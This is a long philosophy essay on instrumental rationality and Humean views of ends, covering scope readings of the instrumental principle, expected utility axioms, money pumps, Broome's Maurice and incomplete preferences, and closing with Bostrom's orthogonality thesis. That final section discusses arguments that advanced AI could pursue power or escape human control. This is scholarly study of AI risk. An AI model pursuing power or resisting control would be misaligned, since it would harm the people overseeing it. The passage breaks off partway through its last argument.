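Suppose a man intends to murder his business partner and believes that he can do it only if he buys poison today. If the instrumental principle implies that he ought to buy it, something has gone badly wrong. Whether it does depends on how much of the sentence the word "ought" governs:

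- Narrow scope: if he intends the murder and believes that buying poison is necessary, then he ought to intend to buy poison.
- Wide scope: he ought to make it the case that, if he intends the murder and believes that buying poison is necessary, he intends to buy poison.

On the narrow reading, his intention and belief together imply that he ought to buy the poison. On the wide reading, the rule forbids only keeping the end while refusing the means. He can also comply by giving up the murder, so it does not follow that he ought to buy the poison.

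Wallace takes the wide reading from John Broome and compares it with a rule of logic. If someone believes *p* and believes that *p* implies *q*, it doesn't follow that he ought to believe *q*, because his grounds for *p* may be terrible, in which case he should drop *p*. Finlay reaches the same reading through the example of a husband who plans to give his wife a sapphire ring and discovers he could get one only by stealing it.

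The wide reading also weakens Korsgaard's shorter argument, because both versions of the principle she considers there give the agent a reason for the means. A rule against a combination gives no such reason, so its defender doesn't have to trace one back to the end. The wide reading has an awkward consequence, though, because the murderer would satisfy it if he persuaded himself, on no evidence, that he could manage without poison. A defender can answer that the murderer has then broken a different rule, about belief, but it seems odd that this satisfies the instrumental principle just as well as abandoning the plan.

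*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* keeps something closer to the narrow reading but distinguishes kinds of "ought". The murderer *technically* ought to buy the poison, which means only that his determination to commit the murder makes buying it necessary for him. It may also be true that he *prudentially* ought not to buy it, since prison would be bad for him, and if there are moral norms, they override both. The technical "ought" no longer applies once he gives up the murder. The paper adds that a person can have a subjective reason for an end, which consists in wanting it more than the alternatives, even when no objective standard supports it. This blocks Korsgaard's inference from "there must be a reason for the end" to "there must be a norm for ends". She would probably reply that calling this a reason only renames the fact that the person wants the end.

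Under Korsgaard's own account, the murderer faces a stricter requirement, because she reads Kant as holding that anyone who chooses an end thereby wills his principle of action as a law for everyone. Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, applies this to G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso and infers that the killer would have to drop his plan simply because he had understood what choosing involves.

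Kong thinks this is neither Kant's view nor an improvement on it. In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that willing the end already contains willing the means, as one concept contains another, whereas the moral law needs an entirely different kind of proof. Instrumental requirements are also conditional, because a person can always escape one by abandoning the purpose. What they require depends heavily on knowledge of causes, so Kong places their authority partly in theoretical reason. We can then judge the Mafioso's efficient plan by a moral standard outside instrumental reasoning. If instrumental reasoning already contained the moral law, it would be harder to see what a moral criticism of the plan was aimed at.

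Kong's reading of the *Groundwork* has a good deal in its favour. It is less effective against Korsgaard's argument itself, since she holds that Kant reached her position only after the *Groundwork*. Someone could agree with Kong about Kant and still think that commitment to an end needs a norm to support it.

### What is wrong with refusing the means?

A ban on a combination of attitudes still needs an explanation of what is wrong with the murderer who keeps his plan but won't buy the poison. Broome starts from the idea that someone who intends an end is set on making a proposition true. If the murder can happen only if the murderer buys poison, he must also be set on making it true that he buys it, or he defeats his own aim.

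Wallace objects that this proves too much. To reach his eleven o'clock class he must leave by half past ten, and he must also crush many acorns on the road. He has to intend to leave, but surely not to crush acorns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about a dentist who knows that removing a tooth will cause pain. She need not intend the pain, because she thinks the tooth will come out whether or not she does, but she does have to intend to use her instruments. The incoherence therefore arises only when someone believes that achieving the end depends on *intending* the means now, and such cases may be quite rare.

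Wallace himself explains the rule by appealing to beliefs. A person who intends something must believe it is possible. If he also believes it is possible only if he intends to take a certain step, and he knows he doesn't intend to take it, then his beliefs are inconsistent. A critic can reply that the person might avoid the inconsistency by wrongly believing that he intends the step. Wallace answers that people usually know what they intend, so this mistake would be irrational too.

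If Wallace is right, the instrumental principle does not quite stand on its own, because it depends on consistency in belief. But consistency in belief does not determine which ends an agent should adopt.

### Is there a rule at all?

Finlay thinks both sides are arguing about something that does not exist. He holds that a command of reason must be possible to break and so plainly reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. Versions of the instrumental principle that mention desires fail the second requirement, as the case of world peace shows. The best version requires a person either to intend the means he believes necessary or to stop intending the end. Finlay accepts that this version is reasonable but argues that nobody can break it.

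He says that to intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, which is already an intention to take whatever means are necessary. Suppose someone wants to spot a kitten on a dark floor and believes that he must turn on the light to do so. As long as he believes this, his efforts to find the kitten will be directed at turning on the light, and not at startling the fish, even if the light also does that. So a person who doesn't intend the means he believes are necessary no longer intends the end.

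Finlay interprets the usual counterexamples differently. Korsgaard describes a woman who resolves to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when it is time to ride. Another example is a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. Finlay thinks that each has dropped the resolution, perhaps only for a minute and perhaps while pretending otherwise. They may still *wish* they had kept it.

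This is persuasive about intentions a person has clearly in mind, but less so about standing intentions, which people have even while thinking of other things. The shopper may intend all morning to buy groceries and know that she has to leave now, yet stay in her chair with a novel. Finlay can say that her intention has lapsed or her memory has failed, and that talk of standing intentions is a useful simplification. But if she gets up ten minutes later without making a new decision, it seems more natural to say that she had intended to go all along.

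Finlay's test is also a problem for Korsgaard. She says that someone who doesn't follow the instrumental principle is not willing the end, which makes it hard to see how anyone could will an end and break the principle. She answers that a person can break it sometimes but not always, because someone who always broke it would not be a unified agent. Finlay replies that a rule one must not *always* break is like the advice to brush one's teeth, and still allows one to break it today.

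He keeps some instrumental "oughts". "If you want to see a defence of rationalism, you should read Korsgaard" is good advice, but it is information about a means, not a general command to take means. On his view, each desire supplies a standpoint from which its own satisfaction matters.

### A tortoise with a shopping list

Some Humeans have tried to ground the principle in a further desire. Perhaps nearly everyone wants to take the means to their ends, and evolution explains why. Finlay notes that some people could lack such a desire. A deeper problem goes back to Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895).

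Carroll's Tortoise accepts two premises but refuses the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants it and still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles then adds another premise, that if all three are true, the conclusion must be true, and so on without end. However many premises the Tortoise accepts, he still has to infer the conclusion from them.

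In the practical version, the shopper intends to buy groceries and believes that she must get on her bicycle to do so, but she isn't moved to get on it. Suppose someone gives her a second end, that of taking the means to her ends. Getting on the bicycle is now a means to this end too, but the new end doesn't help, because she still isn't moved to take the means to her ends. A third end, that of taking the means to the second, would fail for the same reason.

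Peter Railton and James Dreier both published essays in 1997, in the same volume as Korsgaard's. Railton took the regress to show that practical reasoning cannot be entirely hypothetical. At some point, a person must respond to the fact that something is a means to her end without needing another end to make that fact matter. Dreier concluded that the instrumental principle binds people regardless of their desires, because someone who lacked it entirely could not be guided by reasons. He did not think this helped morality much. A person who lacks a moral principle can still acquire a desire that leads him to act as it requires, but no added desire could replace the instrumental principle.

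A Humean can accept the regress but deny that it reveals a norm. The shopper may lack a disposition to move from an end and a belief about means to an intention, just as the Tortoise lacks a disposition to infer. A disposition is not another end, so no regress begins. This account correctly explains how means–end reasoning works, but it doesn't by itself explain why someone who has the disposition and fails to exercise it has done anything wrong. A Humean could treat the lapse as a mere malfunction, like a clock losing time. Korsgaard would object that this again reduces the principle to a description.

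### Sliding down instead of up

Millgram (2022), in *Practical Nihilism*, describes Korsgaard's reasoning as a two-front argument. Instrumentalism sits between richer views, on which reason also criticises ends, and nihilism, on which nobody can rationally work out what to do. Korsgaard suggests that any argument for moving from nihilism to instrumentalism also supports accepting norms for ends, and that a nihilist can raise against instrumental reason any doubt an instrumentalist raises about those norms, so nobody can stop at instrumentalism. She concludes that one must accept norms for ends, because she thinks nihilism is not a practical option. Millgram replies that if nihilism is an option, her argument is incomplete, and one could just as well have no norms of action at all.

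He argues for going down because he thinks people are so bad at working out what to do that they hardly know what doing it well would look like. For centuries, physicians used treatments that didn't work, although they often cared a great deal about curing their patients. More recently, surgeons commonly injected cement into fractured bones without reliable evidence that it helped. After two careful studies found it no better than a placebo, spine surgeons testified at a conference that they had seen it relieve pain in patient after patient.

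These examples show that wanting an end badly does not make people check whether their means work. They are weaker evidence that there is no standard to meet, since we call the treatments failures because they did not heal anyone. Millgram recognises part of this difficulty. Some of his argument depends on describing what human capacities are for, and he grants that such descriptions make sense only to people with some grasp of means and ends.

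An instrumentalist can use Dreier's regress to resist the claim that the means-end rule depends on further norms, such as moral principles. Without a disposition to take means, no end could guide a person, whereas someone with no moral principles can still be guided by the ends he has. But the regress does not answer Millgram, who can agree that agents need the disposition and still doubt that people are much good at using it.

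## Does decision theory leave the choice of ends open?

The instrumental principle covers the simple case of one end and a means necessary for it. People usually have many ends at once and seldom know for certain what their actions will bring about. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, handles these harder cases, and many of its users regard it as instrumentalism in mathematical form. Hampton (1992), in *Rational Choice and the Law*, calls rational choice theorists "unabashed Humeans" for this reason.

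### Putting numbers on beliefs and ends

Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, considers whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her boat is seaworthy. A year on a sound boat has a utility of 200 for her, a year on a boat with storm damage has a utility of 20, and staying in her home town has a utility of 100 either way. To find the expected utility of each option, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results:

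- Boat: 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110
- Home: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

So she should live on the boat. The probabilities stand for her beliefs and the utilities for her ends, and either can change without the other. If a surveyor's report lowers the chance that the boat is sound to 40%, the boat scores 92 and she should stay at home. She should also stay if her beliefs don't change but she comes to care more about her friends, so that home is worth 120. She can't use the calculation to decide whether a year at sea deserves a 200.

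Decision theory derives an agent's utilities from her preferences. Frank Ramsey (1926), and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944), proposed measuring how much people want things by the gambles they would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, because only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful.

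Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility exactly when her preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
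- Independence: if she likes A at least as much as B, she still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

The axioms concern only how preferences fit together. Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger can assign a utility of 1 to the destruction and 0 to the scratch, and still satisfy all four axioms.

### Losing money by one's own standards

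Many theorists defend the axioms by showing that people who violate them can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 99 |
| 2 | C | B | 98 |
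| 3 | B | A | 97 |

The agent has A again but is three units poorer. It would rather have A and 100 units, which it could have kept by refusing every offer, so its preferences have led to a result that is worse by its own standards. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) extends this style of argument to the other axioms. He finds compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity.

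The agent in the table treats each offer as if it were the last, and the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to this. Suppose the agent knows the whole sequence in advance, and knows that the trader will leave after one refusal. Accepting the second offer would lead to A with 97 units, while refusing would leave the agent with C and 99. It prefers C to A, so it will refuse. It therefore pays one unit at the first offer to get C instead of A, which is an ordinary purchase.

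Foresight does not help against a more persistent trader. In a version devised by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, the trader returns for three rounds whether or not the agent swaps, and each time offers the thing the agent prefers to what it is holding. In the last round the agent will certainly swap. In the second round, if it holds C, swapping will leave it with A in the end and refusing will leave it with B, so it swaps. The same reasoning makes it swap in that round whatever it holds. In the first round, swapping therefore leads to A with 97 units and refusing leads to B with 98. The agent prefers A to B by more than one unit, so it swaps, and loses three units knowing exactly what will happen.

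The agent could still escape by resolving at the start to buy C and refuse everything afterwards. To keep that resolution, it would have to turn down a second-round swap that it would by then prefer to make. Gustafsson argues against relying on such resolutions.

The money pump therefore depends on which offers the agent will get, what it knows about them, and whether it can stick to a plan. It also assumes that the agent cares about money and keeps the same preferences throughout. An agent that never meets such a trader loses nothing, so the pump works best as evidence of a conflict already in the agent's preferences. Less obviously, the argument assumes that the A the agent holds at the end is the same outcome as the A it held at the start. The agent might say that having A after turning down B is different from simply having A.

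### Maurice chooses a holiday

In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) uses this possibility to argue against many modern Humeans. He distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think only that no preference is irrational, from moderate Humeans, who add that some combinations of preferences are. For example, moderate Humeans think it is irrational to have cyclical preferences, or to prefer one means to another when the only difference is that it leads to a result one likes less. Most people who treat the axioms as the whole of practical rationality are moderate Humeans.

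In Broome's example, Maurice is offered two options at a time. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look like a cycle.

Maurice has an explanation. If he stayed at home after turning down a mountaineering trip, he would look like a coward, and nobody would think him a coward for turning down Rome. So there are two ways of staying at home, and he ranks four outcomes, from best to worst:

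1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

This ranking contains no cycle, and Maurice seems reasonable. But we can remove any cycle in anyone's preferences the same way, by dividing one of the options into "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C". If agents may divide outcomes as finely as they like, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices.

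Broome considers two ways to prevent this. We could count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any division but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in ways that do not justify a preference. Suppose Maurice had no worry about cowardice and distinguished the two ways of staying at home simply because they were different. Under either rule, his preferences would then count as cyclic. But both rules rely on reason to determine which differences may matter to a person, and a Humean thinks that reason cannot determine this. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

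His conclusion is about practical preferences, meaning preferences between options that someone could choose between. Maurice will never have to choose between staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down mountaineering. Given his other preferences, transitivity still determines how he must rank them. So the axiom still constrains his preferences, but only in comparisons that no choice could reveal.

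### Can Maurice's own preferences settle it?

James Dreier tried to use those hidden comparisons to rescue the moderate Humean. On his proposal, two outcomes are different if there are circumstances in which the agent really does prefer one to the other, so the standard comes entirely from the agent. If Maurice cares that the alternative to staying at home was mountaineering, he is rational. If he hasn't noticed that his preferences go in a circle, or has noticed but doesn't care about the difference, he is irrational.

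Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, raises the case of Mauricette as an objection. She makes the same three choices as Maurice for another reason: she loves skiing and loves Rome, but being in Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Unlike Maurice, she would not rank staying at home after turning down Rome above mountaineering, yet she seems no less rational than he is. This shows that one fixed question does not work for everyone. But Dreier can ask Mauricette about Rome instead, since that is the outcome she divides in two. Mamou replies that people would then have to examine a great many impossible choices before they could call themselves rational. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to make decisions, but a smaller one for the claim that there is a fact about whether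 Mauricette's preferences cohere.

It is harder to say what makes it true that Maurice prefers one way of staying at home to the other, since he could never choose between them. If preferences are only patterns of choice, nothing makes it true, and Broome's argument succeeds. Philip Pettit's proposal avoids this problem by counting outcomes as different when they differ in some quality the agent cares about, without defining caring in terms of preferences between outcomes. Humeans can supply an account of such caring. In Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001), for instance, something is dear to a person roughly if the thought of it, fully and vividly present to her mind, would please her. If the thought of staying at home as a coward pains Maurice, and the thought of staying at home instead of going to Rome does not, these are two different outcomes for him. If both thoughts affect him in the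 same way, they are the same outcome and his preferences are cyclic.

I think Pettit's reply to Broome is the right one for a Humean, but it requires a theory of what goes on in people's minds. Thoma reports that many decision theorists avoid needing such a theory by treating utilities as only a convenient summary of preferences.

Mamou defends the moderate Humean by arguing that decision theory tests an agent's preferences for consistency only once we have a description that includes everything she cares about. Maurice may say that three outcomes capture what matters to him or that four do, but not both. Mamou applies this to an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same policies are described by the number of deaths, most prefer the gamble to 400 certain deaths. To call these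 people inconsistent, we must assume that they care only about how many live and die. Mamou admits that an argument against Humeans could still succeed at the earlier stage, when someone decides which description is right. His defence therefore places Broome's problem outside decision theory but doesn't solve it.

### Does the theory require more than taking means?

Hampton has another objection to the Humean reading. She reports an argument by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman that telling people they ought to maximise utility already gives them an end that comes from reason. A Humean can answer that maximising utility just means doing as well as possible by the ends one has, so utility is not a further end. But this answer requires the axioms to express what it takes to do well by one's ends, and it isn't clear that they all do. Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory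 as a Theory of Reason*, therefore distinguishes two views of the theory. David Gauthier treats it as an account of instrumental reason, while Leonard Savage's work suggests a purely formal account of reasoning that is not instrumental.

Independence is the axiom that causes most trouble. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in 1953, someone draws one of a hundred tickets and makes two separate choices:

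| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First choice: safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice: gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice: safer | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the gamble in the second. Let the utility of $0 be 0. In each choice the last column is the same for both options, so it cancels out. The first preference then implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utility function can satisfy both preferences.

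These people understand the odds and want the money, so it is hard to say which means they have failed to take. They may mind losing a certain gain more than they mind a slightly worse chance. Hampton's chapter *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998) concludes that such violations can seem so reasonable that the theory fails as an account of instrumental reasoning, and that the theory's structure is "too consequentialist". A defender can remove the conflict by redescribing the first $0 as "$0 and the regret of having thrown away $2,400", but this is the same method Maurice used.

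A defender might instead argue that people who violate independence do badly by their own standards over a series of choices. Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) answers with a dilemma. If someone cares about the riskiness of a prospect for its own sake, her choices may serve her ends well even if they cost her money. If she cares only about final outcomes, she can avoid the costly choices without giving up her attitude to risk. Thoma concludes that instrumental rationality permits more than expected utility theory does. An instrumentalist can accept this and keep a weaker theory, so the Allais choices count more against expected utility theory than against instrumentalism. Hampton's larger claim in *The Authority of Reason*, that even instrumental reasons require an objective authority, would apply to the weaker theory too.

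In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick proposed adding conditions on rational preferences instead of removing them. The first is that a rational person's preferences should be integrated, meaning that she has no preference she would prefer not to have. A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes fails this test. Nozick also thought that a rational person will want the preconditions of making any choices at all, such as staying alive and being able to learn about her options, unless she has a particular reason not to. This second condition comes close to prescribing ends, though they are ends that help with almost any others. Hume's man with the scratched finger could still pass the first test by being content with his preference, and could claim a particular reason for an exception to the second. Nozick thought that nobody yet had a theory of rational ends good enough to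 refute Hume's remark.

### Must an agent be able to compare everything?

Completeness requires a person to have a view about every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If preferences are just choices, completeness is trivial, since a person who has to choose will choose something. But most philosophers think of preferences as judgements, and many of them think reason constrains the judgements people make without requiring a judgement about every pair. Richard Jeffrey required only that a person be able to fill the gaps in their preferences without violating the other axioms.

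Suppose a woman has no preference between a nursing post and a place in an orchestra, and would still have none if the nursing post paid slightly less. She is not indifferent, because if she were, a small pay cut would make her prefer the orchestra. She starts with an offer of the nursing post, swaps it for the orchestra place, and then swaps that for the nursing post at lower pay. In neither swap did she accept something she liked less than what she gave up, but she has ended up with a worse version of her original offer.

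Gustafsson regards money pumps against incomplete preferences as compelling. The forum essay *There are no coherence theorems* disputes this, pointing out that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's show only that an agent who violates an axiom does not count as an expected utility maximiser, and do not mention exploitation. The woman can also protect herself with a policy of never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down, which would let her keep the orchestra place. Unlike the agent with cyclical preferences who resolves to stop at C, she never has to act against a preference to follow her policy, because she has no preference between the orchestra and the lower-paid post. She does have to remember what she has turned down, but it is hard to see why that would be irrational.

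Gaps cause a different difficulty when chance is involved. Caspar Hare (2010) discussed cases like this one. A coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains the nursing contract and which the orchestra contract, and someone adds a pound to the left envelope. However the coin landed, the woman has no preference between the envelopes' contents, since a pound is too little to give her one. Yet each envelope gives her an even chance of either job, and the left one also contains a pound. Any utility function that filled her gaps would favour the left envelope. She therefore seems to have a reason to take it, even though she knows she would have no preference if she saw inside both. Harvey Lederman has recently raised a related problem for options that differ along several dimensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both arguments as attempts to show that incomplete preferences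 are paradoxical.

If completeness is not a requirement, a single utility function cannot represent every rational agent's ends. Theorists can instead use a set of functions, one for each acceptable way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences. Many then rule out an option only if another does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. Isaac Levi allowed an option only if it is best on at least one function. More cautious rules choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. These rules can leave or settle ties in different ways, and the woman's ends do not determine which rule she should adopt. If completeness is a requirement, she has to form a view on how music compares with nursing, but the axioms allow whichever view she forms.

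## Could an intelligent agent have any final end at all?

The axioms of decision theory allow an agent to rank almost anything highest, but they don't guarantee that a capable agent could exist with every such ranking. Nick Bostrom claims, in his orthogonality thesis, that such an agent could exist, with few exceptions. In his words, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary."

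### Possible agents and likely agents

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. One point might be a brilliant machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He accepts that a simple system's storage limits which goals it can have. He also accepts that an agent has a goal only if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, and this connection may itself take some intelligence.

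One objection to the thesis is that a very intelligent agent would discover what is good and therefore want it. The objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate. Bostrom thinks he can also answer it without relying on Hume. An extremely intelligent agent might never acquire the beliefs that motivate by themselves. It might also steer events skilfully without anything much like human beliefs and desires. And even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them.

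All this concerns which agents are possible. How likely each one is depends on how agents are made. Bostrom notes that his thesis doesn't make it easy for designers to give a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, whatever end they choose. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says that the thesis contributes only one premise to the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic, namely that high capability doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. The difficulty of instilling the right goals is a separate premise, and Tarsney is unsure of it. He also imagines agents with randomly generated utility functions, but only to represent ignorance about their ends, not to predict them.

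Philosophers have invented several agents with very strange ends, which are open to different objections. It might be impossible for any agent to have such an end. If it is possible, the end might be incomprehensible to everyone else, understandable but irrational, or free of error and merely repellent. Only impossibility would directly refute the orthogonality thesis.

### Mud and radios

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says that he wants a saucer of mud and that he doesn't want it for anything. A listener who took him seriously would try to find out what seemed desirable to him about the mud. The man might enjoy the feel of it, treat it as a symbol, or want something to call his own. Anscombe thought that if he rejects every such suggestion, we no longer understand his claim to want it.

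Anscombe's argument rules out very few ends, because the agent only has to see something good in what it wants, even if the thing isn't really good. She thought that even Satan's "Evil be thou my good", in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, makes sense if Satan can say what is good about it, for instance that it keeps his will from submitting to anyone.

The man who says he wants mud but sees nothing desirable in it is unintelligible, but he isn't obviously impossible. An engineer could build a machine that gathered mud ingeniously, and Anscombe's argument would give us grounds only for denying that it *wants* the mud. Bostrom can accept this, because he allows for powerful systems without human-like desires. But his thesis then covers anything that reliably steers events towards a result, whether or not it wants things in the ordinary sense.

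Quinn imagines a man who turns on the radios he sees, though he does not want music, news or even a break from the silence. Such a man is clearly possible, since a simple device with a sensor could do the same. It is less clear whether he has an end. Suppose he moves to a town with more radios, learns to pick locks, and carries spare batteries. It would be hard to predict where he will go next without supposing that he is aiming at something. Quinn could still say that the man has no reason to turn on radios, but that doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis, because lacking a reason doesn't make him any worse at reaching them.

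### Is it a mistake not to care about Tuesdays?

Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is easier to understand, because he wants to avoid pain on the other six days like everyone else. Parfit considers the man irrational, which fits Parfit's view that suffering matters whether or not anyone cares about it. The philosopher R. M. Hare once cheered up a Swiss guest who had concluded that nothing matters by explaining that the word "matters" only expresses somebody's concern. In *Normativity*, Parfit replies that Hare doesn't understand one use of the word, and that some things, such as suffering, do matter.

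Sharon Street rejects the idea that anything matters independently of what agents value. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", agents whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly, and argues that they make no mistake. In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) describes Street's wider theory as purporting to assume nothing about what is worth valuing, while still allowing that people can be mistaken about what is normatively true for them. For example, a man who didn't care what happened to him on future Tuesdays would still be wrong by his own standards if he forgot that his dental appointment was on a Wednesday.

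Street thinks the Tuesday man looks irrational mainly because people imagine him vaguely. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) summarises two ways Street fills in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges an agonising operation for the next day to avoid a milder pain later in the week, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it. He is then more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference. In the other, he stays indifferent on Tuesday. He feels the pain but remains calm, like a monk walking on hot coals, so it is no longer obvious that he suffers or that he was foolish to choose the pain.

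Chappell objects that the calm man isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he would notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. He cares about how pain feels, and it happens to feel different on that day. Chappell proposes a test with a machine that can produce any experience. The man must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, during which he would believe it was Wednesday and so couldn't detach himself from the pain. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell thinks he is plainly irrational.

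This is a good objection to using the calm man as a defence of Parfit's man. But Chappell's verdict on someone who chooses Tuesday rests, as he says, on intuition, and Street could answer that such a person is coherent, very strange, and not mistaken about anything. The test also assumes that such a person could exist. So even if Chappell is right, Bostrom can accept that the man is irrational but possible.

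Parfit's description fits the midnight version best, since his man cares about pain in the normal way during a Tuesday. In this version, we may be able to find a mistake without appealing to what matters in itself. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, discusses David Sobel's principle that if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help bring that about. On Tuesday the man will want the agony to stop, so by Sobel's principle he already has a reason on Monday to prevent it.

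Shemmer agrees with Sobel that reasons come from what people care about, but rejects Sobel's principle. Sobel defends it on the grounds that it helps people serve their concerns, which assumes that future concerns already count. Shemmer also imagines learning that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live only to get rich. He doubts that he must start working now for the success of a life he doesn't find attractive. He thinks future reasons sometimes bear on present choices, and to varying degrees. Sobel's principle wouldn't apply to the calm man, because the pain never comes to bother him.

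### A coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula whose only aim is to maximise the suffering of others, and whose attitudes are perfectly coherent. His aim is easy to understand, he makes no errors about means, and he would endorse his cruelty however long he reflected on it. Those who think that reason requires concern for others will call him irrational as well as repellent, but they need an argument that doesn't depend on finding a conflict among his attitudes.

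Street accepts that such a Caligula would have reason to torture people, but this need not excuse him. According to a reader's comment on the blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), Street separates moral reasons from what a person has reason to do overall. One can then say that Caligula acts wrongly even though he has no reason to stop. The commenter thinks that such a Caligula would plausibly not be morally good, whatever anyone's attitudes are, but leaves open whether his actions would be immoral or whether he would fall outside morality altogether, like a shark. They infer that a follower of Street should accept moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, even though truths about reasons do. Someone who believes that moral wrongness always gives people a reason to stop will find this hard to accept.

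Candace Vogler reached a similar conclusion about vice from a starting point closer to Anscombe's. In *Reasonably Vicious* (2002), she accepted that people act for the sake of something they see as good, whether as pleasant, useful or fitting. She argued that a vicious person can do this and still reason well. A swindler who enjoys luxury and chooses his victims carefully sees something good in what he is doing, and his actions serve his aims. Although he is a bad man, he may be making no mistake in practical reasoning.

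Vogler's argument gives the orthogonality thesis some support, because it removes one reason to think that a skilled reasoner must have good ends. But the swindler wants familiar things, such as luxury, which many decent people also like. Vogler therefore doesn't show that someone could pursue mud as such, with no thought of pleasure, use or fitness.

### Must an agent's wants mostly make sense?

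Donald Davidson's work on interpretation contains an argument that very strange agents are impossible. He asked how anyone could find out what another being believes and wants. A man who pours a tin of paint into a river might want to pollute it, or he might want clean water and believe that paint purifies it. Any action fits countless pairs of beliefs and wants. Davidson concluded that an interpreter can work out a being's beliefs and wants only by assuming that the being is largely consistent, that most of its beliefs are true, and that it mostly wants things the interpreter considers worth wanting.

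So far, this is only advice for interpreters. The argument threatens the orthogonality thesis when combined with another claim Davidson accepted, that having beliefs and wants consists in being open to this kind of interpretation. If that claim is right and the assumption of good sense fails completely for something, that thing has no ends, not even peculiar ones.

Broome's example of Maurice suggests that an interpreter can't work out an agent's utilities from its choices among gambles by assuming only that the agent is consistent. If the interpreter may divide outcomes as finely as he likes, he can make any pattern of choices look consistent. He has to assume that some differences don't matter to the agent, so Davidson was right that interpretation needs assumptions about what agents care about.

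However, these assumptions can be much weaker than the assumption that the agent shares our values. A machine whose only final end is to make paperclips might want steel, electricity and working tools, and have mostly true beliefs about metal. Nearly all of its wants make sense if we suppose that it wants to make paperclips, and that supposition is simple and easy to test. Davidson asked only that *most* of an agent's attitudes be sensible, and a capable agent has far more wants for means than final ends. His argument works better against an agent with a huge, disorderly collection of unrelated final ends, because an interpreter might never find a pattern in its behaviour.

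### Would a general intelligence question its ends?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different doubt, about what the word "intelligence" means. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an argument with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

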